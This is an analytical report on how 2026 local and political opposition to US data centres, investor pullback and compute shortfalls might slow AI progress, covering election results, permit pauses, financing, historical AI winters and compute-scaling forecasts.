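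Opponents' motives affect what would settle the dispute. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the Texas governorship, says she doesn't hate data centres but objects to how they take advantage of the state. She wants laws that would make developers hire union labour, prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and give up their subsidies. She also wants to ban secrecy agreements and give communities a say over where data centres are built. A rich company can meet most of these demands by paying more, but that wouldn't satisfy someone who opposes data centres because they fear superintelligence.

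A bipartisan Senate bill proposes a bargain of this kind. Data centres using 20 megawatts or more would pay the extra cost of upgrading the power system, and in return the government would issue permits faster (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*). If opponents accept such terms, their campaign could make data centres more expensive but quicker to build.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

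Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to *Q1 2026* by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The second-quarter count was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch had begun tracking that quarter. Data Center Watch also identified 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii.

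These totals are a poor guide to how much computing power the opponents prevented. The headline figures count a project delayed by three months the same as an abandoned one. A company may also win approval later or build the same data centre in another county, and the totals for earlier quarters don't show this.

The dollar values are hard to interpret too, because the announced cost per gigawatt varies so widely. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX's proposed data centre at Starbase in Texas would cost $24 billion and have its own gas plant of about 750 megawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Meta announced $1 billion for a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, Ohio, or about $0.7 billion per gigawatt, a figure that presumably leaves out most of the chips or covers only a first phase. The $198 billion of projects in the first half of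 2026 would amount to about 6 gigawatts at the Starbase price and about 280 at the Piqua price, which is several times more than the country is likely to add in 2028.

Companies would never have built many of these projects anyway. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) reports that requests for grid connections in Texas exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, partly because some applicants are considering several sites at once. If the disputed projects were typical and companies would have built only 35% of their capacity, the 6 gigawatts falls to about 2. The true figure would be higher if opponents are more likely to notice projects close to construction, as they may be. The count also leaves out data centres that companies never proposed because they expected opposition.

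Even 6 gigawatts in half a year is modest compared with what companies are building. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers planned to complete 140 projects with a combined demand of 16 gigawatts in 2026. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects 33.8 gigawatts in 2027 in the 20 leading states. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that additions in 2025 were a record.

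One count does show a small decline in construction. The property company CBRE found 5.99 gigawatts of data centre capacity being built at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 a year earlier, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?* CBRE mainly covers rented space in established markets, and building was shifting to places with more land. Developers blamed zoning, permits and the difficulty of getting enough power.

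### The votes of November 2026

During 2026, opponents of data centres moved from fighting single projects to seeking statewide moratoriums. Legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums early in the year, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on the largest new data centres. New York is not among the four states with the most capacity planned for 2028, so her decision mattered more as an example to other governors than as a loss of compute.

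On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against development. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, takes this count from the election website Ballotpedia. The one result that did not go against development was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Granville, Urbana, Piqua and several other towns there approved outright bans. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A town in Wisconsin now requires a public vote on any development costing over $450 million. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory.

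Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. But measures reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 out of 41 overstates how often a typical American town would refuse a data centre. The capacity at stake also varied a great deal. Some towns voted before anyone had proposed a data centre there, whereas Piqua already had Meta's project. Herrera (2026) reports in *Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting bigger* that Piqua's residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Even if Meta gave up the project's full 1.4 gigawatts, that would be about 2% of the 62.2 gigawatts that Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add in 2028.

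An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that data centre regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, since a voter can have several major reasons and still care most about the price of food. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so the result doesn't show which one worried voters.

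It is also hard to tell how many votes data centres changed. A Newsweek analysis found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats (reported in Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). But Republicans were more supportive on average and lost seats everywhere, so this pattern would have appeared even if nobody had cared about data centres. Campaigns evidently thought the subject mattered, since they spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Groups funded by the AI industry also spent millions but achieved little.

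### What the new governors can do

In 12 states, the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause on data centre construction, according to The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry*. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) uses a database of projects to estimate how much construction the new governors could affect. Thomas expects pauses in some of the largest markets and new rules across the country, but doesn't expect the construction boom to end.

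Governors' powers differ by state. Ohio's incoming governor, Amy Acton, can halt state permits by executive order in January, but she needs the legislature to extend a freeze on tax credits. In Iowa and Nevada, the incoming governors have promised only to end tax breaks, which would raise costs but not ban construction.

Texas matters most because it accounts for 41% of the new American data-centre capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, changed his position during the campaign, a year after calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development". In August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused approvals to switch on large new ones. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres until the reviews were complete.

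In October, campaigners discovered that the agency's automated system had kept approving some construction permits during the pause. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and made companies apply on paper. Hinojosa predicted that Abbott would lift the pause straight after the election on 3 November. His office notified the agency on 13 November that the pause was over, and the agency was issuing permits again by the 16th. One of the first went to the gas plant for SpaceX's data centre at Starbase. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, had not yet published the findings that Abbott had told the agency to wait for. It plans to release them on 10 December, and regulators are due to discuss them a week later.

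Hinojosa has promised to stop new permits until the legislature passes protections, so companies have until she takes office on 19 January to get as many as they can. She can then replace Abbott's orders and choose who chairs the environmental agency and the utility commission, though the state Senate must confirm any new commissioners.

That pause could last under five months if Hinojosa lifts it when the protections pass, but would last more than seven if she waits until they take effect. The legislature meets from 12 January until about the middle of the year, and most of the laws it passes would take effect only on 1 September. SemiAnalysis told Curi that a hold of more than six months would cause extended delays in Texas.

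She burned a copy of the tax-break law in a campaign video, but after winning the election she told broadcasters that Texas had always been pro-business and that she looked forward to working with Elon Musk if it benefited Texans. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's late rush of permits would make Democrats demand more from her, making an early deal with developers less likely.

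### How much of the 2028 capacity is at risk?

Just after the election, the Swiss bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the capacity America was expected to add in 2028. *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026) takes the figure from Reuters and gives no method for it. UBS may well have taken the share of planned capacity in states whose new governors promised pauses, then subtracted projects that would escape them. Texas's share alone is above 30% in SemiAnalysis's forecast, so UBS probably did not assume that every project in those states would stop.

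The table compares this estimate with others. The last column multiplies each share by SemiAnalysis's forecast of 62.2 gigawatts, except for Morgan Stanley's estimate, which was already in gigawatts.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share of 2028 additions | Gigawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curi | Capacity that could face delays in all states | Nearly two thirds | About 41 |
| SemiAnalysis | All new capacity in Texas | 41% | About 26 |
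| UBS | Capacity at risk from pauses | About 30% | About 19 |
| Morgan Stanley | Capacity likely to open in 2029 instead | About 8% | About 5 |

Morgan Stanley's number is the lowest because it is a forecast of delay, while the others measure how much capacity a pause might affect. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that the bank expects the large cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans. UBS said in August that American construction was unlikely to stop, but that local worries would force the industry to change how it builds (TMTPost's *瑞银：美国AI数据中心建设不会停摆，监管重点转向电力与成本分担*). The capacity "at risk" in UBS's November estimate may therefore be delayed rather than cancelled.

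By a rough calculation, the pause in Texas could push about 7.5 of the state's 26 gigawatts, or 12% of the national total, from 2028 into 2029. This assumes that half of the 26 gigawatts still lack a permit when Hinojosa takes office, that the pause delays each of those projects by seven months, and that their opening dates were spread evenly over 2028. Projects due in the last seven months of the year, which make up seven twelfths of the 13 gigawatts without permits, would then slip into 2029. The loss would be larger if Ohio and Georgia did the same, and much smaller if companies got most of their permits before 19 January.

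### Bills in Congress that would limit AI directly

A data centre pause restricts one input to AI development but doesn't limit how developers use the chips they already have. Three bills in Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would regulate the most capable models directly. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

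The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would give officials more direct control over the speed of AI progress than any other proposal described here. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The government could also hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

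Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, but independent organisations would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on outside testers, and it would set no binding federal safety standards. Requiring a licence to release a model could delay customers' access by months without preventing the developer from training the next one.

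None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect progress on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's proposed ban or a safety bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican.

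Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but they disagree about data centres. Progressives want to stop construction, while moderates want hearings first and then a broad set of laws. Rike and Buchanan counted 54 Democratic seats in the Senate, with two more races leaning Democratic. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats the party would need four Republicans. The party also expects President Trump to veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so with 56 seats Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans in a full Senate.

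Some Republicans are moving towards restricting data centres. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) reports that on 11 November Hawley became the most senior Republican to back a nationwide moratorium on them. Trump still defends the construction boom, but his administration is less permissive about AI models. Hashim and colleagues say the administration already operates something like the approval system in Schiff's bill, and a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A compromise on testing models therefore seems more likely than a federal halt to construction.

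Even a quick agreement would take time to have an effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. If the bill became law in spring 2027, the limits on capability growth could not begin until autumn 2028.

### Can developers get round a pause?

Most of the data centres due in 2027 are too far along for a pause on new permits to stop them, according to industry analysts. Barkin and colleagues found that about 25 of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year were already under construction by 1 November. But Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* cites a forecast of 37 gigawatts for 2027, of which about 20 had not begun clearing land by early August. A typical project takes 18 months from land clearing to opening, so most of those 20 gigawatts would open in 2028 or later.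 The research firm SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts in 2027.

The two accounts differ over how far companies will fall short of their plans, but both suggest that more than 20 gigawatts will open in 2027 whatever the new governors do. But projects under construction are not entirely safe. Abbott's August order delayed permission to switch on data centres, which affects buildings that are nearly finished. An owner with its own gas plant may also need an air pollution permit late in the process.

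For data centres planned for later years, companies can look for places with less opposition. TechRepublic's *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built* expects large developers to relocate if communities are too hostile, and lists Alaska, Pennsylvania, West Virginia and the Canadian province of Alberta among the places that want data centres. Several companies already spread their risk. Oracle's co-chief executive told investors in September that the company has sites across the United States and abroad, and its executives said they had backup options. Musk responded to the election by saying that data centres in space looked "pretty appealing right now".

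Moving within the United States is made harder by the fact that the states with promised pauses include those with the most spare grid capacity. Goldman Sachs expects electricity supply to tighten only slightly in Texas and Georgia. It sees higher risks to reliability in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest power markets, which may have to turn some data centres away. A company that leaves Texas to escape a seven-month pause could wait longer than that for electricity in Pennsylvania. It would also have to apply for permits again and would probably face local opposition there. Moving makes more sense if the company expects the pause to last for years.

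Building data centres abroad protects AI progress as long as American developers can use them over the internet, which they can for most training and research. But Data Center Watch has begun recording similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

Frontier developers could also outbid other users for whatever capacity exists. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose they wanted 25 of every 100 units of new capacity and pauses removed 20. They could still have their 25 if everyone else made do with 55 instead of 75, a cut of 27%. UBS's estimate implies a loss of roughly 20 units, since the United States accounts for about two thirds of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects worldwide in 2027, and 30% of two thirds is 20%.

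Outbidding other buyers for compute will probably be harder by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while new capacity worldwide grows about 2.5-fold. If the three developers' compute grew threefold a year and the world's 2.5-fold, their share would rise from 25% in 2025 to about 43% in 2028. To protect the same plans, they would then have to reduce everyone else's compute from 57 units to 37, a cut of 35%. The other buyers include Google and Meta, which can also afford to bid. The three developers could probably still get most of what they wanted, but they would pay more for it and have less money for everything else.

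### Opposition or a shortage of power?

Many data centres would be late even if nobody opposed them. According to Business Report, access to electricity is the biggest obstacle, and about 600 gigawatts of proposed American projects still need a power supply. Axios reports that grid equipment is also scarce.

Counts of late projects often mix these causes. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the data centres due in 2026 would be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of that year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction. Sightline listed power constraints, community opposition and equipment shortages as reasons for the delays. Adding Data Center Watch's totals to Sightline's would therefore count some projects twice, and attributing all of Sightline's delays to protest would greatly exaggerate opponents' effect.

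The delays can also overlap. If a project has to wait a year for a transformer, a seven-month permit pause during that wait adds no further delay, as long as the company can order the transformer before it has the permit. If its lenders won't pay for equipment until the permit arrives, the two delays add up to 19 months. Large cloud companies can order early with their own cash, so a pause will probably hurt smaller, indebted builders more.

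Companies that can't get a grid connection soon enough increasingly plan their own gas-fired plants, such as the 35 turbines at Starbase. These plants can create new opponents because they bring noise and pollution to the neighbours. They also need a permit, which a governor's appointees can withhold.

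## What happens if investors pull back?

The companies that buy the most AI chips could keep buying for a year or more without new investors, because they make large profits from other businesses. Smaller cloud companies and some frontier developers could not. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, mainly because investors worried about costs and returns, and opposition to data centres made the fall worse.

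### Where the money comes from

Most of the money for data centres comes from a few companies' earnings from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. They have not yet given totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects its spending to "increase significantly". Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* puts analysts' average forecasts for the same four companies plus Oracle at $777 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027. The analysts expected little growth after that, up to 2030.

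The four companies are running out of spare cash. Their free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) expects the largest cloud companies' free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 and to turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond funds at Invesco, which may own some of these companies' debt.

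Technology companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Amazon has sold bonds worth about $99 billion this year and Google's parent, Alphabet, about $80 billion, while Microsoft has sold none. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing across all borrowers by October, most of it issued by financially strong technology companies. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the bonds sold this year by all financially strong companies outside finance, up from under 6% in 2023, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*.

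Some obligations don't appear as debt. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes such commitments at seven companies. They include over $1 trillion in leases that have not yet begun, and the rest are guarantees and purchase contracts, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Developers without a profitable older business also sell shares, privately or on the stock market. xAI raised $20 billion privately in January, Anthropic has since gone public, and OpenAI may follow. Share sales depend most directly on investors' mood, because the price of new shares depends on how much growth buyers expect. Advertising income hardly depends on it, though a recession would reduce that income. Bond sales are more sensitive to investors' mood than advertising is, but less so than share sales.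 In late November, financially strong American companies could still borrow at interest rates less than one percentage point above the government's, so lenders had not lost confidence in them.

### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. On 5 November it fell 5.5% to 24,315, leaving it 11.9% below that record, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The chip makers AMD and Nvidia lost 17.3% and 9.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

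On 4 December the Nasdaq dropped another 2.4% to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was only 0.5% below its close on 5 November, because shares had partly recovered in between.

Analysts give several causes, one of which is borrowing costs. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) explains that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, to raise money. An extra percentage point of interest on $680 billion of debt costs $6.8 billion a year, which is under 1% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. The same increase matters much more to a small company that borrows most of what it spends. But the US government's ten-year borrowing rate fell on both 5 November and 4 December, so interest rates explain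 the long decline better than they explain its worst days.

Investors also doubt that the spending will pay off. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes the fall to disappointing results and slower growth in Google's search business.

Depreciation, the yearly loss in value of equipment, adds to these doubts. Alphabet generally assumes that servers last six years. If better chips made some servers worthless after three, yearly depreciation on those servers would double.

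Much of the fall in share prices came before the election of 3 November. Mawson quotes the investment firm State Street, which says that chip shares worldwide were already 20% below their peak before the vote and that the election "accelerated a repricing already underway". The day after the vote, shares in data-centre suppliers fell, while shares in the big technology companies that pay for the data centres rose. Investors evidently expected less construction, which would hurt the suppliers but save their customers money. Some investors may have foreseen the result and sold earlier, so backlash could also have contributed to the fall before the election.

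The December fall had more to do with particular companies. OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and Nvidia postponed a quarterly report after finding serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record the same day, according to the Chinese business news site 每经网. Investors had therefore probably not lost faith in AI as a whole.

Fitzgerald lists only one cut in the four companies' spending plans, Microsoft's reduction from $175 billion to $170 billion for 2026. Microsoft blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. But the companies gave these plans in late October, before the worst of the fall, and their next results are not due until early 2027. Reuters also cites a report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data centre projects by three smaller companies.

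Companies now list backlash as a risk to their investors. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, warned in its prospectus that public fears "could lead to governmental or regulatory restrictions or prohibitions" on AI, Axios reports. Lawyers include every plausible danger in such documents, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely SpaceX thinks restrictions are. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that opposition and cancelled projects were "sapping confidence" among investors.

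### When funders gave up on AI

AI research has lost funding before, in periods known as "AI winters". In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. In his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), Lighthill saw value in automating specific tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the two. The methods used in this work succeeded on small puzzles but failed on realistic problems, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

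The council then withdrew support from most British AI groups, though work continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. Large-scale public funding returned only in 1983, when Britain started the £350 million Alvey Programme for advanced computing, partly because it feared Japanese competition.

American funders also lost patience. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a five-year programme on speech recognition in 1971. By 1976 a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise about 1,000 words and had largely met the programme's goals, but DARPA did not pay for a successor. IBM kept working on speech with its own money, and the statistical methods it helped develop later became dominant in the field.

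The second AI winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and often ran them on expensive specialized computers. The programs were hard to maintain, and in 1987 the market for those computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. The same year Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, cut AI funding severely. Pamela McCorduck writes in *Machines Who Think* that he dismissed expert systems as clever programming.

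Research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, survived on small budgets. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research centre, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits, and banks later used its successors to read cheques. Researchers' computers kept improving because businesses and households were buying computers for other reasons.

In one respect, a loss of funding would do more damage today than in the 1970s, because frontier research needs billions of dollars' worth of chips and sales to AI companies now pay for much of the improvement in those chips. But funding would also be harder to cut off. In the 1970s a few officials could end most AI research in a country, whereas frontier developers now have many investors and large revenues from customers.

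### The telecoms and dot-com bust

In the late 1990s investors funded internet companies and the fibre-optic cables meant to carry their traffic. WorldCom, a telecoms company, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko found in *Internet traffic growth* (2003) that it was nearly doubling each year, which was still very fast but far too slow to fill the new cables. According to press reports in 2002, less than 5% of American fibre was in use.

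The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending by 2003. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Global Crossing had built a worldwide fibre network and owed about $12 billion. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

Internet use kept growing through the dot-com crash. Odlyzko found that traffic still nearly doubled each year afterward. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3% in 2000 to about 16% in 2003. Amazon survived partly because it had borrowed €690 million in February 2000, a month before the market peaked. Later internet companies could buy network capacity cheaply because earlier investors had already lost the money they spent building it.

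The Federal Reserve says investment in data centres may soon exceed the pace of the 1990s telecoms boom. But AI chips are unlikely to stay useful for as long as the fibre laid during that boom. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the two booms, points out that short-lived hardware makes up more of the cost this time. Unused fibre from 2001 was still valuable ten years later, whereas a ten-year-old AI chip would probably cost more in electricity than its work was worth. The power connections and buildings would last longer. AI companies also don't yet have nearly as much unused capacity as the telecoms industry did, since Microsoft and others say they can't meet demand.

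### How long a funding cut takes to reach AI training

Companies order equipment long before they use it, so a fall in investment affects compute only after a delay. Epoch AI has estimated the usual delay for different ways of getting more:

| Source of extra compute | Time from decision to use |
| --- | --- |
| Renting existing chips | Almost none |
| Buying chips | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
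| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expanding a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

If investors refused to fund any new data centres from January 2027, builders could still finish many of those already under way, with completions continuing through 2027 and 2028. The shortfall would appear later and would outlast the funding freeze, because builders would need another year or more to complete new projects after funding resumed. A chip maker that had cancelled a factory might take four or five years to replace it.

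Chips that companies already own also keep working after a crash. Sales have been doubling every nine months, so all the AI chips sold so far have about five times the computing power of those sold in the latest quarter. Ignoring chips that wear out, if quarterly sales suddenly halved and stayed there, the world's AI computing power would still grow by about 40% over the next year, compared with 150% on the old trend.

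Contracts slow the effect further. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it can't simply stop buying when its shares fall. Most of the bonds that the largest technology companies sold in 2025 run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the BIS, an international organisation of central banks. Lenders can refuse new loans, but they generally can't demand early repayment of these bonds just because they have become nervous.

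The delay is much shorter for a developer that needs investors' money to pay its current bills. At the rate of its third-quarter loss, OpenAI would use up $11 billion about every three months. If it couldn't raise more money, it would have to cut research or charge customers more well before a halt in construction affected its compute.

### Would AI slow down or change owners?

A crash could slow AI sharply because much of the planned growth depends on outside money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cites industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, with about half coming from outside sources, mostly as debt.

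Companies in this business also depend heavily on one another. Chip makers invest in their customers and sometimes promise lenders that used chips will keep a minimum value. If a cloud company fails, its chip maker can lose a customer and an investment, and have to pay the lender. America's largest banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in this financing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Large losses might make banks more cautious about lending even to sound projects.

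But the biggest companies could keep increasing their spending without new borrowing. Forecasts suggest they will spend $1.08 trillion in 2027 and have free cash flow of minus $200 billion, so they could pay for about $880 billion from their operations. That is 13% more than forecast spending for 2026, though far less than the planned increase of 39%.

Some of that cash comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $11.5 billion more than they earned in the third quarter, leaving out OpenAI's stock-based pay, or $46 billion a year at that rate. Even if all of that money went to the five big companies and then disappeared, they could still afford to spend about $834 billion, 7% more than in 2026. The loss could be larger, because the five companies are also counting on much higher payments from these developers in future.

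The same five companies might choose not to spend the money they have. When the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value in 2022, they responded by pausing the growth of their capital expenditure for about a year. It slipped from $159 billion that year to $154 billion in 2023, then rose to $241 billion in 2024. That pause came before most of the AI boom. A similar pause now would limit their spending to roughly $750 billion in 2027, some $330 billion less than analysts expect.

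If only the weaker companies lost their funding, the main effect on AI would be a change of owners. Microsoft or Google could buy a bankrupt cloud company's data centres cheaply and start using the chips again, much as Global Crossing's buyer took over its cables. Frontier developers might even gain from lower rents for computing power. But the new owner could use the chips for advertising or ordinary cloud services instead. A failed developer's research teams might also break up before anyone rescued them.

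So far, lenders have distinguished between strong and weak borrowers. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record on 5 November, while strong companies' borrowing costs have changed little relative to the government's. Oracle is much larger than CoreWeave, but lenders have begun to demand more from it too, and its shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years on 4 December. If the same happened to Amazon or Alphabet, a change of owners would protect AI progress much less, because few other companies could afford to take over their plans.

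## How much would AI slow if money or computing power fell?

If AI developers lost a tenth of their compute once, and their compute then grew as fast as before, AI progress would fall about six weeks behind. If their compute grew half as fast for years, capability might also grow about half as fast, and the delay would keep getting longer. These estimates come from simple mathematical models, and the main doubt is whether better algorithms, or AI systems that do research, could make up for the missing chips.

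### Why capability may keep pace with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. It uses the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates these by giving each AI over a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve that shows how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

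Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add: if one doubles twice a year and the other once a year, their product doubles three times a year. So

horizon growth = e × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

where e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when that product rises by 1%.

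They then assume that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute, and that improvements get harder to find:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = constant × (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed amount of experimental compute, efficiency keeps rising, so the right-hand side shrinks and progress slows. Progress stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. That requires algorithmic efficiency to grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two assumptions combine into

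horizon growth = e × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. The paper estimates e at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so each doubling of compute eventually lengthens the horizon about 1.85 times. This roughly matches OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

The calculation leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include them and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. A shortage of money would probably slow hiring too, moving the result back towards 50%.

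### How well does the model fit the evidence?

If the first assumption is right, training compute should have the same proportional effect on the time horizon at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes, using similar methods but very different amounts of compute. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores because METR had not measured them directly.

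On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to straight lines with similar slopes across a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute. After allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, a single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% after correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data.

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the paper doesn't treat the check as decisive. If the flattening is real, a compute slowdown delays progress much more, because each gain needs a larger multiple of compute. In a version of the forecast that includes the flattening, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. The check also tests only the first assumption, not how much experimental compute improves algorithms.

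### The forecast and the measurements since

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at about its historical rate until around 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast has AI reaching one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches a given task length later at 80% reliability than at 50%, so more of the progress happens after compute growth slows.

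Since then, measured time horizons have exceeded both forecasts. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. If a month means 167 working hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, GPT-5's successors would reach one-month tasks in early 2029. But Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports about 5 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach one-month tasks in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months. They would reach them in spring 2027 if it doubled every four months, the rate given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

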